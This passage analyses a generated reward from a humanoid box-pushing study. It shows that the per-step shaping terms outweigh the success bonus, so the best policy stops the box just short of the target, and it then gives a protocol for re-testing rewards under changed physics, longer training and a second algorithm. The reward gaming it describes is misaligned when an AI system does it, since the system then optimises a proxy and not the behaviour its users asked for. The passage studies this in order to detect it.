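The first package reward that Lee and colleagues print could cause this. It pays a bonus of 8 for success, which the agent receives only once because success ends the episode. The reward also pays at every step for an upright torso, a position behind the box, closeness to the target, a box that does not rotate and a box at rest near the target. If the humanoid holds the box just outside the 0.1-metre limit, those terms alone come to about 0.44 per step. With the study's discount factor of 0.98, several hundred such steps are worth

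0.44 / (1 − 0.98) = 22,

compared with about 8 for finishing at once. The best policy for this reward therefore stops the box just short of the target. A clumsier policy might push the box over the limit by accident and count as a success, and further training could make it less successful.

This may be why the box stopped near the target in the training log from the same task. Lee and colleagues say the policy in the log had trained on this reward, although the component names in the log differ from those in the code. The calculation takes a few minutes and needs no training.

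Before recommending a reward for reuse, an evaluator can freeze its code and train new policies under changed conditions:

1. Change one physical property at a time, such as the mass of the object or the friction of the floor, and train from scratch with new seeds.
2. Train for several times as long in the original environment and score policies saved throughout the run.
3. Repeat the training with a second algorithm.
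4. In every case, record the generated return, the success rate and a separate grade for the parts of the instruction that the success test omits.

Training a new policy on a human-designed reward under the same changes shows whether the task itself has become harder. If success falls only for the generated reward, its original result depended on the old conditions. If success stays high but the grade for how the policy does the task falls, the reward still reinforces success but no longer leads to the behaviour the user asked for.
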